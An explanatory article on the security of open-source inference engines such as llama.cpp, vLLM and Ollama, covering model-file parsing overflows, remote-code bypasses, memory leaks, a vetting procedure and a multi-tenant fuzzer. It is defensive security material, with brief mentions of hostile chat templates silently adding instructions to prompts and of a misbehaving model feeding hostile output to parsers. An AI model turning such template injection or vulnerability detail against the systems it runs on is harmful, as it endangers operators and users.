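# How far to trust open-source inference engines such as llama.cpp and vLLM when deploying language models

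## What an inference engine does and what a deployment trusts it with

Publishers release a language model as a large file of numbers, called weights. An inference engine is the program that loads this file into memory, turns a user's text into numbers, runs the model's arithmetic on them and turns the result back into text. Anyone who wants to run a downloaded model on their own hardware needs one. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranked open-source engines by their stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and llama.cpp came first and vLLM second.

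llama.cpp is a C and C++ program that people mostly run on their own machines. Its developers' main goal, according to their README, llama.cpp's *Inference of Meta's LLaMA model (and others) in pure C/C++*, is good performance with minimal setup on a wide range of hardware. Many users never see its name, because it works inside other products: Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, list Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All among the programs that use it. llama.cpp loads models from GGUF files. The ggml project, which specifies the format, wanted a single file to carry everything a program needs to load a model, so a GGUF file holds the weights, their dimensions and a list of settings. It also states how many arrays of weights follow, what shape each has and at which byte each starts. The engine relies on those numbers when it decides how much memory to set aside and how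 far to read.

In C and C++, the programmer allocates and releases memory by hand. A mistake that makes the program read or write outside its allocated memory, or use memory it has already released, is called a memory-safety bug. Inference code is prone to these bugs. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* points out that models mix trustworthy and untrustworthy inputs, and that the code around them is written in memory-unsafe languages and may parse complex data formats.

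vLLM came out of the University of California, Berkeley, and its purpose, as PyTorch's *vLLM* page has it, is large-scale production traffic on data-center hardware. It is a Python program that directs fast GPU code. Python manages memory by itself, so memory-safety bugs sit mostly in the GPU code and the native libraries underneath. Python brings hazards of its own, though. Its format for storing objects, pickle, can run code at the moment a program reads a file or message. Some publishers also ship Python code along with their model, and a setting named trust_remote_code decides whether that code may run.

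Two other engines that come up often are SGLang, an open-source server for the same kind of work as vLLM, and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. The distinction between local and shared engines is not strict, since llama.cpp includes an HTTP server, llama-server, that can serve several users at once.

The example is a hypothetical firm of 400 people. Staff in every department use its one vLLM server, which has eight GPUs and runs an open-weight vision model. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, and it accepts images as well as text. Some staff also run smaller models through llama.cpp on their laptops, for travel or for documents they would rather not send anywhere.

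### One request through the server

vLLM spreads its work over several processes. API servers take in requests and prepare them, engine cores decide what runs when, and one worker per GPU does the computing. If the firm runs four copies of the model on two GPUs each, that makes 17 processes by the count in vLLM's *Architecture Overview*: four API servers, four engine cores, eight workers and a coordinator. Every API server can pass a request to every engine core, so having four copies does nothing to separate one department from another.

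Suppose someone in accounts photographs an invoice and asks the model to enter it in the ledger. The firm's chat program packs the photo, the question and a description of the ledger tool into an HTTP request, and adds an API key, a secret string that shows the sender may use the server. vLLM checks the key on addresses that start with /v1 and a few similar prefixes. Other addresses on the same port have no such check, and in vLLM's *Security* page the developers single out /invocations, which runs the model for anyone who can reach it. The check itself has also had a hole, OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), which let clients in without the key from version 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0. (A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability. A CVSS score, from 0 to 10, rates how severe a vulnerability is.)

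A language model only continues text, so a chat template turns the conversation into one string, with markers for where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The template is a script in the templating language Jinja2. The software project NobodyWho explains that a GGUF file stores the default template among its settings, and that the template also formats tool descriptions and tool calls. The template usually comes from the model's publisher, so each request usually runs a script that neither the firm nor the engine's developers wrote. The tokenizer then splits the string into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and replaces each with its number.

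A client can include an image in a request to vLLM or give a web address from which vLLM fetches it. Either way, a library has to decode the image from a compressed format, and a small compressed file can expand to gigabytes. By default, vLLM therefore refuses downloads above 256 MB and images above about 179 million pixels. An image at that pixel limit would take up about 680 MB of memory.

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces the next stage through the code as of August 2025. The request gets an ID and joins a queue. The engine works in steps, and before each step a scheduler picks as many requests as memory and a token budget allow, taking those already producing an answer before new ones. The GPUs then run the model once for all of them. This batching makes a shared server affordable, because the GPUs have to read all the weights from memory on each run, whether they are producing a token for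 one user or for fifty.

vLLM joins the texts of all scheduled users into one long sequence and processes them together. It uses position numbers, and masks that specify which tokens each token may draw on, to keep one user's invoice separate from another's salary letter. There is no operating-system barrier between the texts, so they stay separate only if the engine gets its index arithmetic right.

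The same holds for the KV cache. While the model processes a token, it computes intermediate results that all later tokens need, and the engine keeps them so that it need not compute them again. vLLM divides this memory into blocks of 16 tokens, so a prompt of 17 tokens takes two blocks, and a table records which blocks belong to which request. Gordic gives the size of a block, per layer of the model, as

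2 × 16 × (number of key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number).

A model with 8 key-value heads of size 128 and two-byte numbers needs 65,536 bytes per layer to store 16 tokens. With 64 layers, that is 4 MiB for every 16 tokens, or 400 MiB for a conversation of 1,600 tokens. Because this takes so much memory, engines reuse whatever they can. If two prompts begin with the same text, vLLM by default computes that part once and uses the stored blocks for both, even when the prompts come from different people.

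The computation ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary. The engine turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token, with as much randomness as the client asked for. A client can require a fixed format by sending a grammar, and the engine rules out every token that would break it. Third-party libraries such as xgrammar handle most of this filtering. The engine repeats the whole process for each new token until the model produces its stop token or the answer reaches a length limit.

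Here the model answers with a tool call, which is text that names the ledger tool and gives the supplier, date and amount in a structured form. A parser in the engine has to find the call and convert it into fields the chat program can act on. The engine then sends the reply back, often piece by piece while the model is still producing the rest.

On the laptops, llama-server does the same job with fewer parts. According to llama.cpp's *llama-server Development Documentation*, one object holds the loaded model and a set of slots, one for each request in progress, and a layer of routes connects them to HTTP. The guide hosted by Mintlify lists the default address as 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach.

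### Four claims that can fail separately

Encryption protects the invoice on its way to the server, but the engine has to process it in readable form. The engine is therefore part of the firm's trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. The glossary entry for *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, likewise includes hardware, firmware and software.

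The base is larger than the path of a request suggests. It includes the image decoder, which isn't meant to keep salaries secret but runs in the process that prepares other people's prompts, so a memory-safety bug in it could expose those prompts. It also includes PyTorch (the library in which vLLM expresses the model's computation), the GPU drivers and the operating system. Some machines offer attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software they have started. The firm could use it to check which programs it is relying on, but not whether they contain bugs.

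The firm relies on all this for four claims:

- Prompts and weights stay confidential. For this firm the prompts matter far more, since anyone can download the weights. That would change if it trained the model further on its own documents. On a laptop nobody can hide weights from the person at the keyboard, and Chromium's developers rule out that aim for Chrome for the same reason.
- Answers are what the model would give. They may still be false. The claim is only that the engine has not changed them, for instance by applying the wrong template or reading the wrong cache block.
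- Tenants stay apart. A tenant is one of several users or customers who share an engine and should not affect one another. In the firm that could mean each department, or each employee.
- The service stays up.

Tests show that inference engines don't always do what deployments trust them to do. Researchers at the University of Maryland tested vLLM and SGLang by fuzzing, which here meant sending large numbers of generated, overlapping requests from several users. They found 16 vulnerabilities, some of which put one user's prompt into another's session, while others corrupted answers to unrelated questions or froze the server (Brachfeld, 2026). The corrupted answers also worry the researchers because users tend to blame the model for hallucinating, which hides the fault in the engine. Sampling makes the fault even harder to notice, because two answers to the same question normally differ anyway.

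The projects don't vouch for all four claims either. Under llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, the maintainers, who describe themselves as volunteers working on a reasonable-effort basis, do not accept denial-of-service bugs in llama-server as vulnerabilities. They also make anyone who runs several models in shared memory responsible for preventing the models from accessing each other's data. These positions are reasonable for volunteers, but a department that put llama-server on a shared machine would need other ways to make sure the third and fourth claims hold.

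Remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code of their choice on a machine over a network, invalidates all four claims at once. The attacker can then read the prompts, rewrite the answers, stop the service and reach whatever else the machine has access to.

### What the engine's host can reach

An inference engine's process usually has access to a good deal that an attacker could use. Its environment often holds credentials, such as a token for downloading models or keys to cloud storage. The server also sits inside the firm's network, where internal services may accept its connections without further authentication. On a rented cloud machine, it can also reach the provider's metadata service, which may provide more credentials. An attacker can exploit this access without remote code execution. If the engine fetches images from any address a client names, a client can point it at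 an internal service, so vLLM's developers advise operators to list the permitted domains.

The host can also be reached over the network. Even on a single machine, vLLM uses PyTorch's functions for communication between processes, which can open a port on every network interface without authentication or encryption. PyTorch's developers intend these functions for closed internal networks. At the firm, a visitor's laptop inside the firewall could connect.

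vLLM also stores compiled code and other material in cache directories on disk. It reloads these files without checking whether anyone has changed them, and some of the formats can run code. Someone who can briefly write to those directories may therefore get code to run the next time vLLM starts.

On a laptop, llama.cpp normally runs with the permissions of the user who started it, so it can access that user's documents and mail, and often their saved passwords.

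### Who might break the claims

A program's attack surface includes every place where it receives data that an attacker can influence. The request above passed through several such places, and different people control them.

- The model's publisher supplies the weights, the dimensions, the chat template and sometimes Python code. A doctored template can change answers and leave everything else intact. A file that exploits a loading bug can lead to code execution and so break any of the claims. llama.cpp's maintainers advise running untrusted models only inside a sandbox, an enclosure that limits which files, networks and system functions a program can use.
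- A client of the API controls the text, the images, the grammar and the sampling settings. Taking the service down is the easiest thing to try. A single request to vLLM may ask for up to 16,384 separate answers unless the operator lowers the limit. Confidentiality is at risk as well, through parsing bugs and fetched addresses.
- Another tenant is a client too, with a valid key and a place in the same batch and the same cache. This person threatens the separation of tenants most directly, and can slow everyone down without finding any bug.
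- Someone upstream in the software supply, such as the maintainer of a library or a plugin, can break all four claims, because their code runs with the engine's own rights. vLLM's developers tell operators to treat plugins that add web addresses as part of the trusted code, and vLLM loads none of these unless the operator names them. It loads most other kinds of plugin as soon as it finds them installed.
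- The model itself produces text that the engine parses, so a model that someone has trained or prompted to misbehave can feed hostile input to the parser from the inside.

Different parts of this list apply to the firm's two installations. On the server, 400 people have access to one model, which an administrator chose, presumably with some care. A laptop usually has a single user, and by default llama-server accepts no connections from other machines. But each employee can download any GGUF file, possibly from a publisher they don't know.

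## Checking the model files an engine will load

An employee who downloads a GGUF file from an unfamiliar publisher gives llama.cpp billions of numbers and a script. Nearly all of the numbers are weights, which the engine only uses for arithmetic. Bad weights can therefore produce bad answers, even deliberately bad ones, but they don't normally endanger the machine. The danger to the machine comes from the small remainder: the sizes the engine uses to manage its memory, and any code that comes with the model or that its files refer to.

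### Sizes that don't fit

To load an array of weights, an engine multiplies the array's dimensions by the number of bytes per weight, sets aside that much memory and copies the array into it. The multiplication can go wrong because processors store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. With 8 bits, the largest possible number is 255. Suppose a file describes an array of 20 rows and 13 columns with one byte per weight. The array needs 20 × 13 = 260 bytes, but 260 doesn't fit into 8 bits, so the processor keeps only the remainder after division by 256, which is 4. The engine then sets aside only 4 bytes, and if it copies in all 260, the other 256 overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

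Programmers call this an integer overflow. The overwritten memory might hold another user's prompt, or an address that the program will soon jump to. An attacker who made the file also chose the bytes that spill over, so they may be able to redirect the program to run their own code. They need more than the overflow to do this, because modern operating systems shuffle memory addresses to make such targets hard to hit.

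Real engines mostly use 64 bits for sizes, so the limit is 2^64 bytes, or about 18.4 exabytes. No legitimate model is close to that size, but an attacker can still put a size that large in a file's header, because a huge dimension takes up no more room there than a small one.

The remedy is to divide before multiplying. In the toy case, 255 ÷ 13 is a little over 19, so the engine should reject an array of 20 rows. The check is easy to write, but the engine needs it before every multiplication that uses a number from the file. Additions need a similar check, and a single missing check is enough for an attacker.

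llama.cpp's developers have missed some. In July 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) described an integer overflow in the function that opens a GGUF file and reads its header. It could make the program read and write outside its memory, and the developers fixed it in one commit. Eight months later a second overflow turned up in the same function. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the first fix had "overlooked some areas". The program could still compute too small a buffer and then copy at least 528 bytes from the file past its end. Anyone who had installed the first fix and considered the matter closed remained exposed until build b8146.

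The third flaw, which became public later the same month, was in ggml_nbytes, a function that computes an array's size in bytes. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) gives the example of an array exabytes in size for which the function returned 4 MB. (A true size of 2^64 bytes plus 4 MB would give this result.) This does more damage than an error confined to one calculation, because other code uses the result for its own safety checks. A check on whether the array fits into the available memory uses the 4 MB figure and passes the array. The developers fixed this flaw in build b7824, apparently before they fixed the flaw that became public first, in b8146.

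The July 2025 flaw has a severity score of 8.9, while Lutra Security and Intruder, another vulnerability tracker, list 7.8 for the two flaws of 2026. These scores are not directly comparable because they come from different versions of the CVSS scale and rest on different assumptions. Whoever scored the first flaw treated it as an attack over the network that needs no help from a user, whereas the 7.8 is for an attack in which someone on the machine opens the file. The lower score offers little reassurance about the firm's laptops, since employees use llama.cpp to open downloaded files. However, Lutra Security lists remote code execution only as a potential result, and none of this is evidence that anyone has attacked llama.cpp users this way.

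### Bleeding Llama

Bugs like these can occur even in a language that guards against them. Ollama, which builds on llama.cpp, has its own code for reading GGUF files, written in Go. A Go program normally stops with an error if it reaches past the end of an array. Even so, Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory the security company published in May, describes a flaw that let strangers read an Ollama server's memory (CVE-2026-7482, CVSS score 9.1).

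The flaw was in Ollama's quantization code. Quantization stores weights less precisely so that a model needs less memory, for instance in two bytes each instead of four. Ollama took the number of weights from the file's header and did not compare it with the amount of data in the file. Suppose the header lists a million four-byte weights but the file contains only a thousand. Ollama then processes 4,000,000 bytes, of which only the first 4,000 came from the file. The rest is whatever else was in the server's memory, and Ollama writes it into the new model file as if it were weights. This can happen without any calculation overflowing.

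The leaked memory could include system prompts, other users' conversations, and environment variables containing API keys. Engineers often connect Ollama to coding tools such as Claude Code, and the output of those tools then passes through the same memory, according to a Cyera researcher quoted in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability*.

Go did not prevent this because its unsafe package lets programmers switch off the language's protections for low-level work. Cyera found that Ollama used the package in one place, and the flaw was there. Go still had an advantage, since a reviewer looking for the dangerous code would have had very little to read. The exception was in the code that handles large arrays from a file, probably because developers use such shortcuts where there is a lot of data to move. In an inference engine, that data is the weights.

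CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes nearly the same flaw as Cyera's advisory. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and software makers publish vulnerabilities, issued the report two weeks before Cyera's, under the number CVE-2026-5757. Both reports blame an unchecked element count and a call to the unsafe package, but CERT/CC's says that an attacker could write to memory as well as read it. It lists no patch because the center had not managed to reach Ollama's developers. It is unsettled whether the reports describe one flaw or two. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026), a blog post published a few days after Cyera's disclosure, noted that nobody had publicly established whether Ollama's fix covers both.

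Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the public internet. Some of them must already have had the fix, which Ollama's developers had shipped on 25 February in version 0.17.1. It's hard to guess how many, because according to NewMaxx the release notes didn't mark that version as a security update. The estimate leaves out servers inside company networks, where any colleague or visitor could have used the flaw.

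The sources disagree about why so many servers were exposed. Cyera writes that Ollama accepts connections from every network by default. NewMaxx gives the default as the local-only address 127.0.0.1 and attributes the exposure to a setting that Ollama's documentation recommends for remote access. The Hacker News also gives 127.0.0.1 as the default for the Windows version. Checking the address on the machine itself is safer than relying on either account.

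NewMaxx also found no confirmed attacks. That isn't very reassuring, because the server neither crashes nor logs an error when someone uses the flaw.

In this case, the hostile file could come from a client as well as a publisher, because Ollama let clients of its API upload models and by default required no key. Choosing models carefully does not protect against files that clients upload, so CERT/CC advises operators to restrict or disable uploads. The flaw was also in Ollama's own code, so a correct parser in llama.cpp would not have helped. Every program that reads GGUF files with its own code needs its own checks.

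### Code that comes with a model

Some weight files run code by design. PyTorch's older weight files, which end in .pt or .pth, use the pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Loading the file runs these instructions, and one kind calls a function named in the file. Recent versions of PyTorch restrict by default which functions such a file can call, but the format can still express far more than weights need.

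The safetensors format avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions to execute. Each file has a short header listing the name, type, shape and position of each array, followed by the raw numbers. A program that reads the file must still calculate the array sizes correctly.

Most publishers of open models post them on the website Hugging Face, where each model has a repository, a folder containing the weights, a configuration file and sometimes Python code. Publishers add code when a model has a new design that existing libraries can't run. The auto_map entry in the configuration file gives the name and location of the Python class to load. An operator who leaves vLLM's trust_remote_code setting at False is refusing to run such code, but three disclosures between December 2025 and March 2026 showed that vLLM could run it anyway.

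In the first case, NVD's *CVE-2025-66448*, the cause was a class that reads the configuration of one family of Nvidia models. When the class found an auto_map entry, it fetched and ran the code regardless of the setting. The entry could also refer to a different repository from the one the operator had chosen, so the operator might have read every file in the chosen repository and found only an inconspicuous reference to the code. vLLM's developers fixed this in version 0.11.1.

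The second flaw, CVE-2026-22807, affected more models. vLLM has a registry that matches each model with the code to run it. According to OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), the registry went through all auto_map entries and loaded the code they named, again without checking the setting. The code ran while the server was starting, before it took any requests, so API keys and a firewall in front of the API didn't help. Downloading the model first didn't help either, because the flaw also affected models loaded from a local folder. Version 0.14.0 fixed the flaw.

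The third, CVE-2026-27893, remained until version 0.18.0. According to NVD, two of vLLM's model files had trust_remote_code=True hardcoded where they load parts of a model, so the operator's setting had no effect there. GCVE's *GHSA-7972-PG2X-XR59* (2026), a copy of the project's own advisory, identifies the files as nemotron_vl.py and kimi_k25.py. In nemotron_vl.py, the hardcoded line loads the part of the model that processes images. This is relevant to the hypothetical firm, which runs a vision model on its server. Vision models often combine components from different sources, each with its own loading step, and a programmer can forget to apply the operator's setting at any of these steps.

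Another number, CVE-2026-4944, almost certainly refers to the same flaw. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) shows that it came from huntr, a platform for reporting bugs in AI software, and became public on 28 May, two months after GitHub issued the other number. The entry at Rapid7, a security company, lists the same two files and the same line of code, and also describes the flaw as an incomplete fix of the two earlier ones. So someone who compares engines by counting CVEs would find four bypasses of this setting in vLLM, when there were probably three.

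Red Hat, which sells products built on vLLM, states in *CVE-2026-4944* that the flaw mainly affects deployments that load NemotronVL or KimiK25 models. This limits the risk less than it seems to, because vLLM chooses its code according to the architecture named in a model's configuration file, so a hostile publisher can make vLLM use the code for either of these models. An operator who only loads a model of another type from a trusted publisher has little to fear from this flaw, but someone who tries out unfamiliar repositories may be exposed even if they have never heard of either model.

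All three flaws have the same cause. vLLM refuses remote code only if each piece of loading code checks trust_remote_code and follows it. vLLM supports a great many models, contributors keep adding more, and every contributor has to remember the check. Each fix repaired only the places someone had found. It would be sounder to give the engine no remote code to run, and an operator can come close to that without waiting for vLLM's developers.

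A fourth flaw, CVE-2026-41523, had a different cause. In Python, an assert is a line that stops the program if a stated condition is false. Asserts are meant for catching programmers' own mistakes during testing, so Python has an optimised mode that leaves them out to save time. vLLM's developers had used an assert as a security check in the code that loads a model's activation function (a formula the model applies to its intermediate results). Optimised mode removed this check, and according to NVD, loading a malicious model could then run code on the server. Version 0.22.0, released in June 2026, fixed the flaw.

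The practical risk from this flaw is probably small, because an attack needs both a hostile model and an unusual way of starting Python. Operators of older versions can check whether they are exposed by looking for the option -O or the variable PYTHONOPTIMIZE. The flaw is more worrying as a sign of how faulty security checks get into the code, because a reviewer who tested this one in the normal way would have seen it work.

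### Templates that run as code

A GGUF file's chat template can carry an attack, even though the file contains no Python and so looks safer than a Hugging Face repository. In 2024 this was possible in llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* (2026) explains that the package ran the file's template in Jinja2's ordinary environment, where a template can reach Python's own functions, including those that run commands on the machine. The package didn't use Jinja2's sandboxed environment, which is meant for untrusted templates. The flaw has a severity score of 9.6, and version 0.2.72 fixed it.

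The package used the file's own template only if the user had not chosen a chat format and the package didn't recognize the template as a standard one. Altering a standard template makes it unrecognizable, so an altered template met the second condition. The template ran only when the user sent a message, so someone who loaded the model, saw no errors and closed the program would not have tested it.

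A sandboxed template can still do harm because it writes the prompt. It can add an instruction that the user never sees, and it doesn't need any forbidden function to do so. No setting prevents this, so someone has to read the template or compare it with the one in the original developer's repository.

### A procedure for new files

Before it deploys a new model, the firm can take four steps: get the model from a known publisher, accept only safetensors files, pin the files' hashes, and do the conversion and first load in a sandbox. The table shows how these steps would have worked against the flaws above, assuming that the publisher is honest and still controls their account, and that the engine doesn't have the fixes.

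| Flaw | Known publisher | safetensors | Pinned hash | Sandboxed conversion and first load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size overflows in llama.cpp | Stops it | Only if the firm makes its own GGUF file | Stops a later swap only | Own conversion stops it |
| Bleeding Llama | No help, since an API client can supply the file | No help | No help | No help |
| Code in pickle files | Stops it | Stops it | Stops a later swap only | Confines the code |
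| vLLM's trust_remote_code bypasses | Stops it in most cases | No help | Stops a later swap, but not in a second repository | Blocks code from the network, and confines other code during the test |
| vLLM's assert check | Stops it | No help | Stops a later swap only | Confines the code during the test |
| Template in llama-cpp-python | Stops it | No help | Stops a later swap only | Confines the code during the test |

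The first column looks best, but it depends most on its assumption. A known publisher is a reason to expect a harmless file, but relying on one involves no check of the file itself and fails if someone steals the publisher's password. Anyone can open an account with a similar name, so the administrator should follow a link from the developer's own website rather than pick the first search result. Many GGUF files come from people who converted somebody else's model, so a famous name in the title may not identify who made the file. Still, Red Hat falls back on trust in the source for the flaw in its own products. It recommends loading only trusted models and restricting access to outside repositories.

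Requiring safetensors addresses the risk from pickle but none of the other risks in the table. A repository that uses the format can still be unsafe, because the flaws in vLLM worked through the configuration file and Python code that accompany the weights. The administrator can also remove that code. If the firm's copy contains no Python files and no auto_map entries, including in the sections for components such as the image encoder, the three bypasses have nothing to run. vLLM has its own code for most well-known architectures, so a model with one of them will usually still load. If it doesn't load, the model depends on the publisher's code, which someone can read before the firm decides whether to use it.

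A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one byte of the file does. Pinning means recording the hashes of files that someone has checked and refusing any others. This helps if someone later takes over the publisher's account or replaces the file on the firm's own storage. It doesn't protect the first download, because a hostile file can be hashed and pinned like any other. The pin also has to cover every file, including the configuration and the template. On Hugging Face, a commit hash does this for a whole repository, whereas a branch name such as "main" refers to whatever the publisher posted last. A commit hash doesn't cover a second repository of the sort that CVE-2025-66448 could bring in. To prevent that, the server must load from a local folder and have no route to Hugging Face when it starts.

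For the laptops, the firm can make its own GGUF files by downloading the original safetensors weights and converting them with the tool in the llama.cpp project. This takes more effort than downloading a finished file, but the converter writes a new header from the arrays it has read, so false sizes from a stranger's GGUF file never reach the laptops. The converter itself has to read untrusted files, and for some models it may run the publisher's code to handle the tokenizer. It should therefore run in a sandbox without network access or credentials, and the administrator should copy out only the finished file. The converter copies the template unchanged, so the administrator still needs to read it.

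Where the firm has to use someone else's GGUF file, a short script can check the header before any engine opens it. For each array, the script multiplies the dimensions by the size of the number format, adds the starting position and compares the result with the length of the file. An array of 4,096 by 4,096 two-byte weights, for instance, needs 33,554,432 bytes between its starting position and the end of the file. Plain Python suits the task because its integers don't overflow. The check would have caught the false sizes behind Bleeding Llama if Ollama had run it on uploads. It would probably have caught the llama.cpp files too, since a size has to be enormous to overflow 64 bits and no real file is exabytes long. It doesn't detect bugs in other parts of the parser.

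The administrator then loads the model for the first time in the same version of the engine that the firm will use, again without network access or credentials. If loading the model triggers an attempt to fetch code, the attempt fails and the administrator can see it in the log. A crash is a reason to reject the file, even though the cause may only be an incompatibility. The test should include some real conversations, with images and tool calls if the firm uses them, because code in a template may not run until the first message.

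A test load that shows nothing suspicious doesn't prove a file is safe, though, because hostile code can check for a network connection and do nothing if there is none. Conversion leaves the original file in the sandbox, but after a test load the same file moves to the real server, where it runs alongside the prompts of 400 people. The server therefore needs its own limits on what the engine can reach, even if the test found nothing suspicious. It also needs a current version of the engine, because these steps don't fix engine bugs that the next file could exploit.

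One administrator can go through this procedure for each model on behalf of all the firm's employees, then put the approved files, with their hashes, in a shared folder that other staff can read but not change. Employees who want a model for a train journey can copy it from there. Somebody has to keep the folder stocked, because employees will presumably go back to downloading their own models if it lacks the ones they want.

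## Tracing what a request can do to the server and to other users

Even if the firm chose its model carefully, its vLLM server takes input from 400 people all day. Someone can attack the server directly with a single malformed request. Valid requests can also interfere with one another because they share memory, a scheduler and a cache. Developers who test requests one at a time are unlikely to notice this interference.

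### A broken image and a video decoder

Address space layout randomization (ASLR) makes overflows hard to exploit by shuffling memory addresses. An attacker has to guess where the target is, and a wrong guess normally crashes the program.

From version 0.8.3, vLLM could leak a memory address to clients. When a client sent an image that the Python library PIL couldn't read, vLLM returned PIL's error message, which included the address. According to NVD, this cut the number of guesses an attacker needed to work out the server's memory layout from 4 billion to about 8, or from roughly 32 unknown bits to 3. If the server takes a minute to restart after each wrong guess, the time needed to try every possibility falls from about 7,600 years to eight minutes.

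To exploit a leaked memory address, an attacker also needs a memory-safety bug, and vLLM's video support had one. vLLM decodes videos with OpenCV, a computer-vision library that includes a copy of the media library FFmpeg. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* traces the bug to FFmpeg's decoder for the image format JPEG2000, which could write more data into a buffer than the buffer could hold. With both flaws, an attacker could run commands on the server by having it process a video from a URL. The combination is tracked as CVE-2026-22778, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) gives it a severity score of 9.8.

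The score is based on an attacker who has no account. A default vLLM installation requires no key, and setting one would not have stopped the attack, because it also worked through the unprotected /invocations address, according to GitLab's copy of the advisory. Servers without a video model were not affected. The firm chose its model for images, but many open vision models also accept video, so the firm could have been exposed through a feature it didn't use.

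Each of these flaws looks less serious by itself. A memory address in an error message does no harm on a programmer's own machine. Without the leaked address, ASLR would have made the overflow hard to use for anything beyond a crash. Someone who rated the two separately might have left both for a later release. An operator should therefore take a small information leak seriously in any engine that also runs decoders written in C, because the other bug an attack needs can be in a project the operator has never heard of.

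The chain of libraries also makes updating harder. An administrator who had updated the operating system's FFmpeg would still have run the old decoder inside OpenCV. In version 0.14.1, vLLM's developers removed addresses from error messages and moved to a repaired OpenCV. Products built on vLLM needed their own updates. NVD's change history shows that Red Hat added advisories on 29 June 2026, almost five months after the flaw became public.

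The repair to the error messages was incomplete because vLLM's developers had put it in a central error handler, and some routes write their own error replies. NVD's *CVE-2026-54236*, published in June, lists several of these routes, including those that imitate Anthropic's API, where a broken image still produced the address. The developers fixed these routes in 0.23.1rc0, a pre-release version. Two months later, OSV's *CVE-2026-73555* described error replies that revealed the server's user name, file paths and Python version until 0.26.0. As with trust_remote_code, the protection worked only where a programmer had remembered to apply it. Neither leak is enough to take over a server, but the first would again help anyone who found another overflow.

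### Prompts sent as numbers

A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Some applications compute the embeddings themselves, and vLLM can accept these in place of text, sent by the client as a stored PyTorch array. vLLM's developers had turned on PyTorch's restriction against code in such files, but they missed a flaw in how PyTorch handles sparse arrays (CVE-2025-62164).

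In a sparse array most entries are zero, so the file lists only the nonzero ones, each with its position. To rebuild the full array, PyTorch sets aside memory for it and writes each listed value at its position. If a position lies outside the array, PyTorch writes outside that memory. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018*, any user of the API could crash the server this way and might be able to run code on it.

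PyTorch can check the positions first, but since version 2.8.0 it does so only on request. *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2025) describes how this change of default made vLLM vulnerable. A reviewer who read only vLLM's code would have had little chance of noticing the problem, because the change was in PyTorch. The flaw affected vLLM versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0, and version 0.11.1 fixed it by turning the check back on.

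That fix later failed because it did not safely handle two arrays loading at once. PyTorch's switch for the check applies to the whole process. vLLM turned it on, loaded an array and then restored the previous setting, so the first load could finish and switch the check off while the second was still running. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) dates this fault from 0.20.2rc0 until 0.26.0, and limits it to servers whose operators had enabled prompt embeddings.

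A client that can get the model to write the hostile data may not need to send it. In CVE-2025-9141, vLLM ran part of a model's output as code.

### How GRIEF looks for interference

Most fuzzers generate strange files or strange single requests, so they rarely find faults that need several users. The University of Maryland researchers whose results Brachfeld reported built a fuzzer called GRIEF to find such faults. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*. They assume the attacker is an ordinary API client who sends only valid requests to documented addresses and can't choose a particular victim or see inside the server.

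GRIEF's input is a trace, a list of timed events. One client might send a long prompt at the start, a second might send a similar prompt 40 milliseconds later, and the first might then disconnect. GRIEF runs the trace against a live server and monitors response times, memory use and KV cache behavior. It keeps traces that cause unusual behavior and changes them slightly by shifting events in time, adding or removing events, or joining pieces of two traces. It can also time a piece that fills the cache to coincide with one that puts the server under heavy load, because this makes faults in the reuse of cached data more likely to appear.

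After each run, GRIEF looks for requests that never finished, long waits, damaged answers and cache memory that the engine did not release. Damaged answers are the hardest to recognize, because a correct engine can also give different answers to the same question. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps affects the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the machine adds the two 0.4s first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. An engine may use different GPU routines for batches of different sizes, and these routines add numbers in different orders. If two tokens have almost the same score, rounding can decide which one the engine outputs, and that token affects the rest of the answer.

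GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious trace with randomness switched off and finds the first token where the replay differs from the original. It then calculates

Δ = log P(replay's token) − log P(original token),

with both probabilities taken from the replay. Suppose the replay chose a token with probability 0.48, and the original token had 0.46. Then Δ is about 0.04 and GRIEF dismisses the difference as rounding. If the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.001, Δ is about 6.9, and GRIEF counts the difference as a fault, because rounding alone should hardly ever produce so unlikely a token. The original token also has to be among the replay's most likely candidates for GRIEF to dismiss the case. The prompts are synthetic and GRIEF keeps their text fixed between runs, so a change in wording can't explain a change in the answer.

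If the engine reports what happens to each cache block, GRIEF can also look for blocks that the engine reused wrongly, even if no answer has changed yet. The researchers file such an anomaly only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the repeat runs.

They ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, with a model of only half a billion parameters so that the tests would go quickly. The paper, from May 2026, reports 15 findings, of which the developers had confirmed 10, and two CVEs. By July Brachfeld put the totals at 16 findings and four CVEs, still with 10 confirmed. The paper's own breakdown is shorter:

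| Type of fault | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
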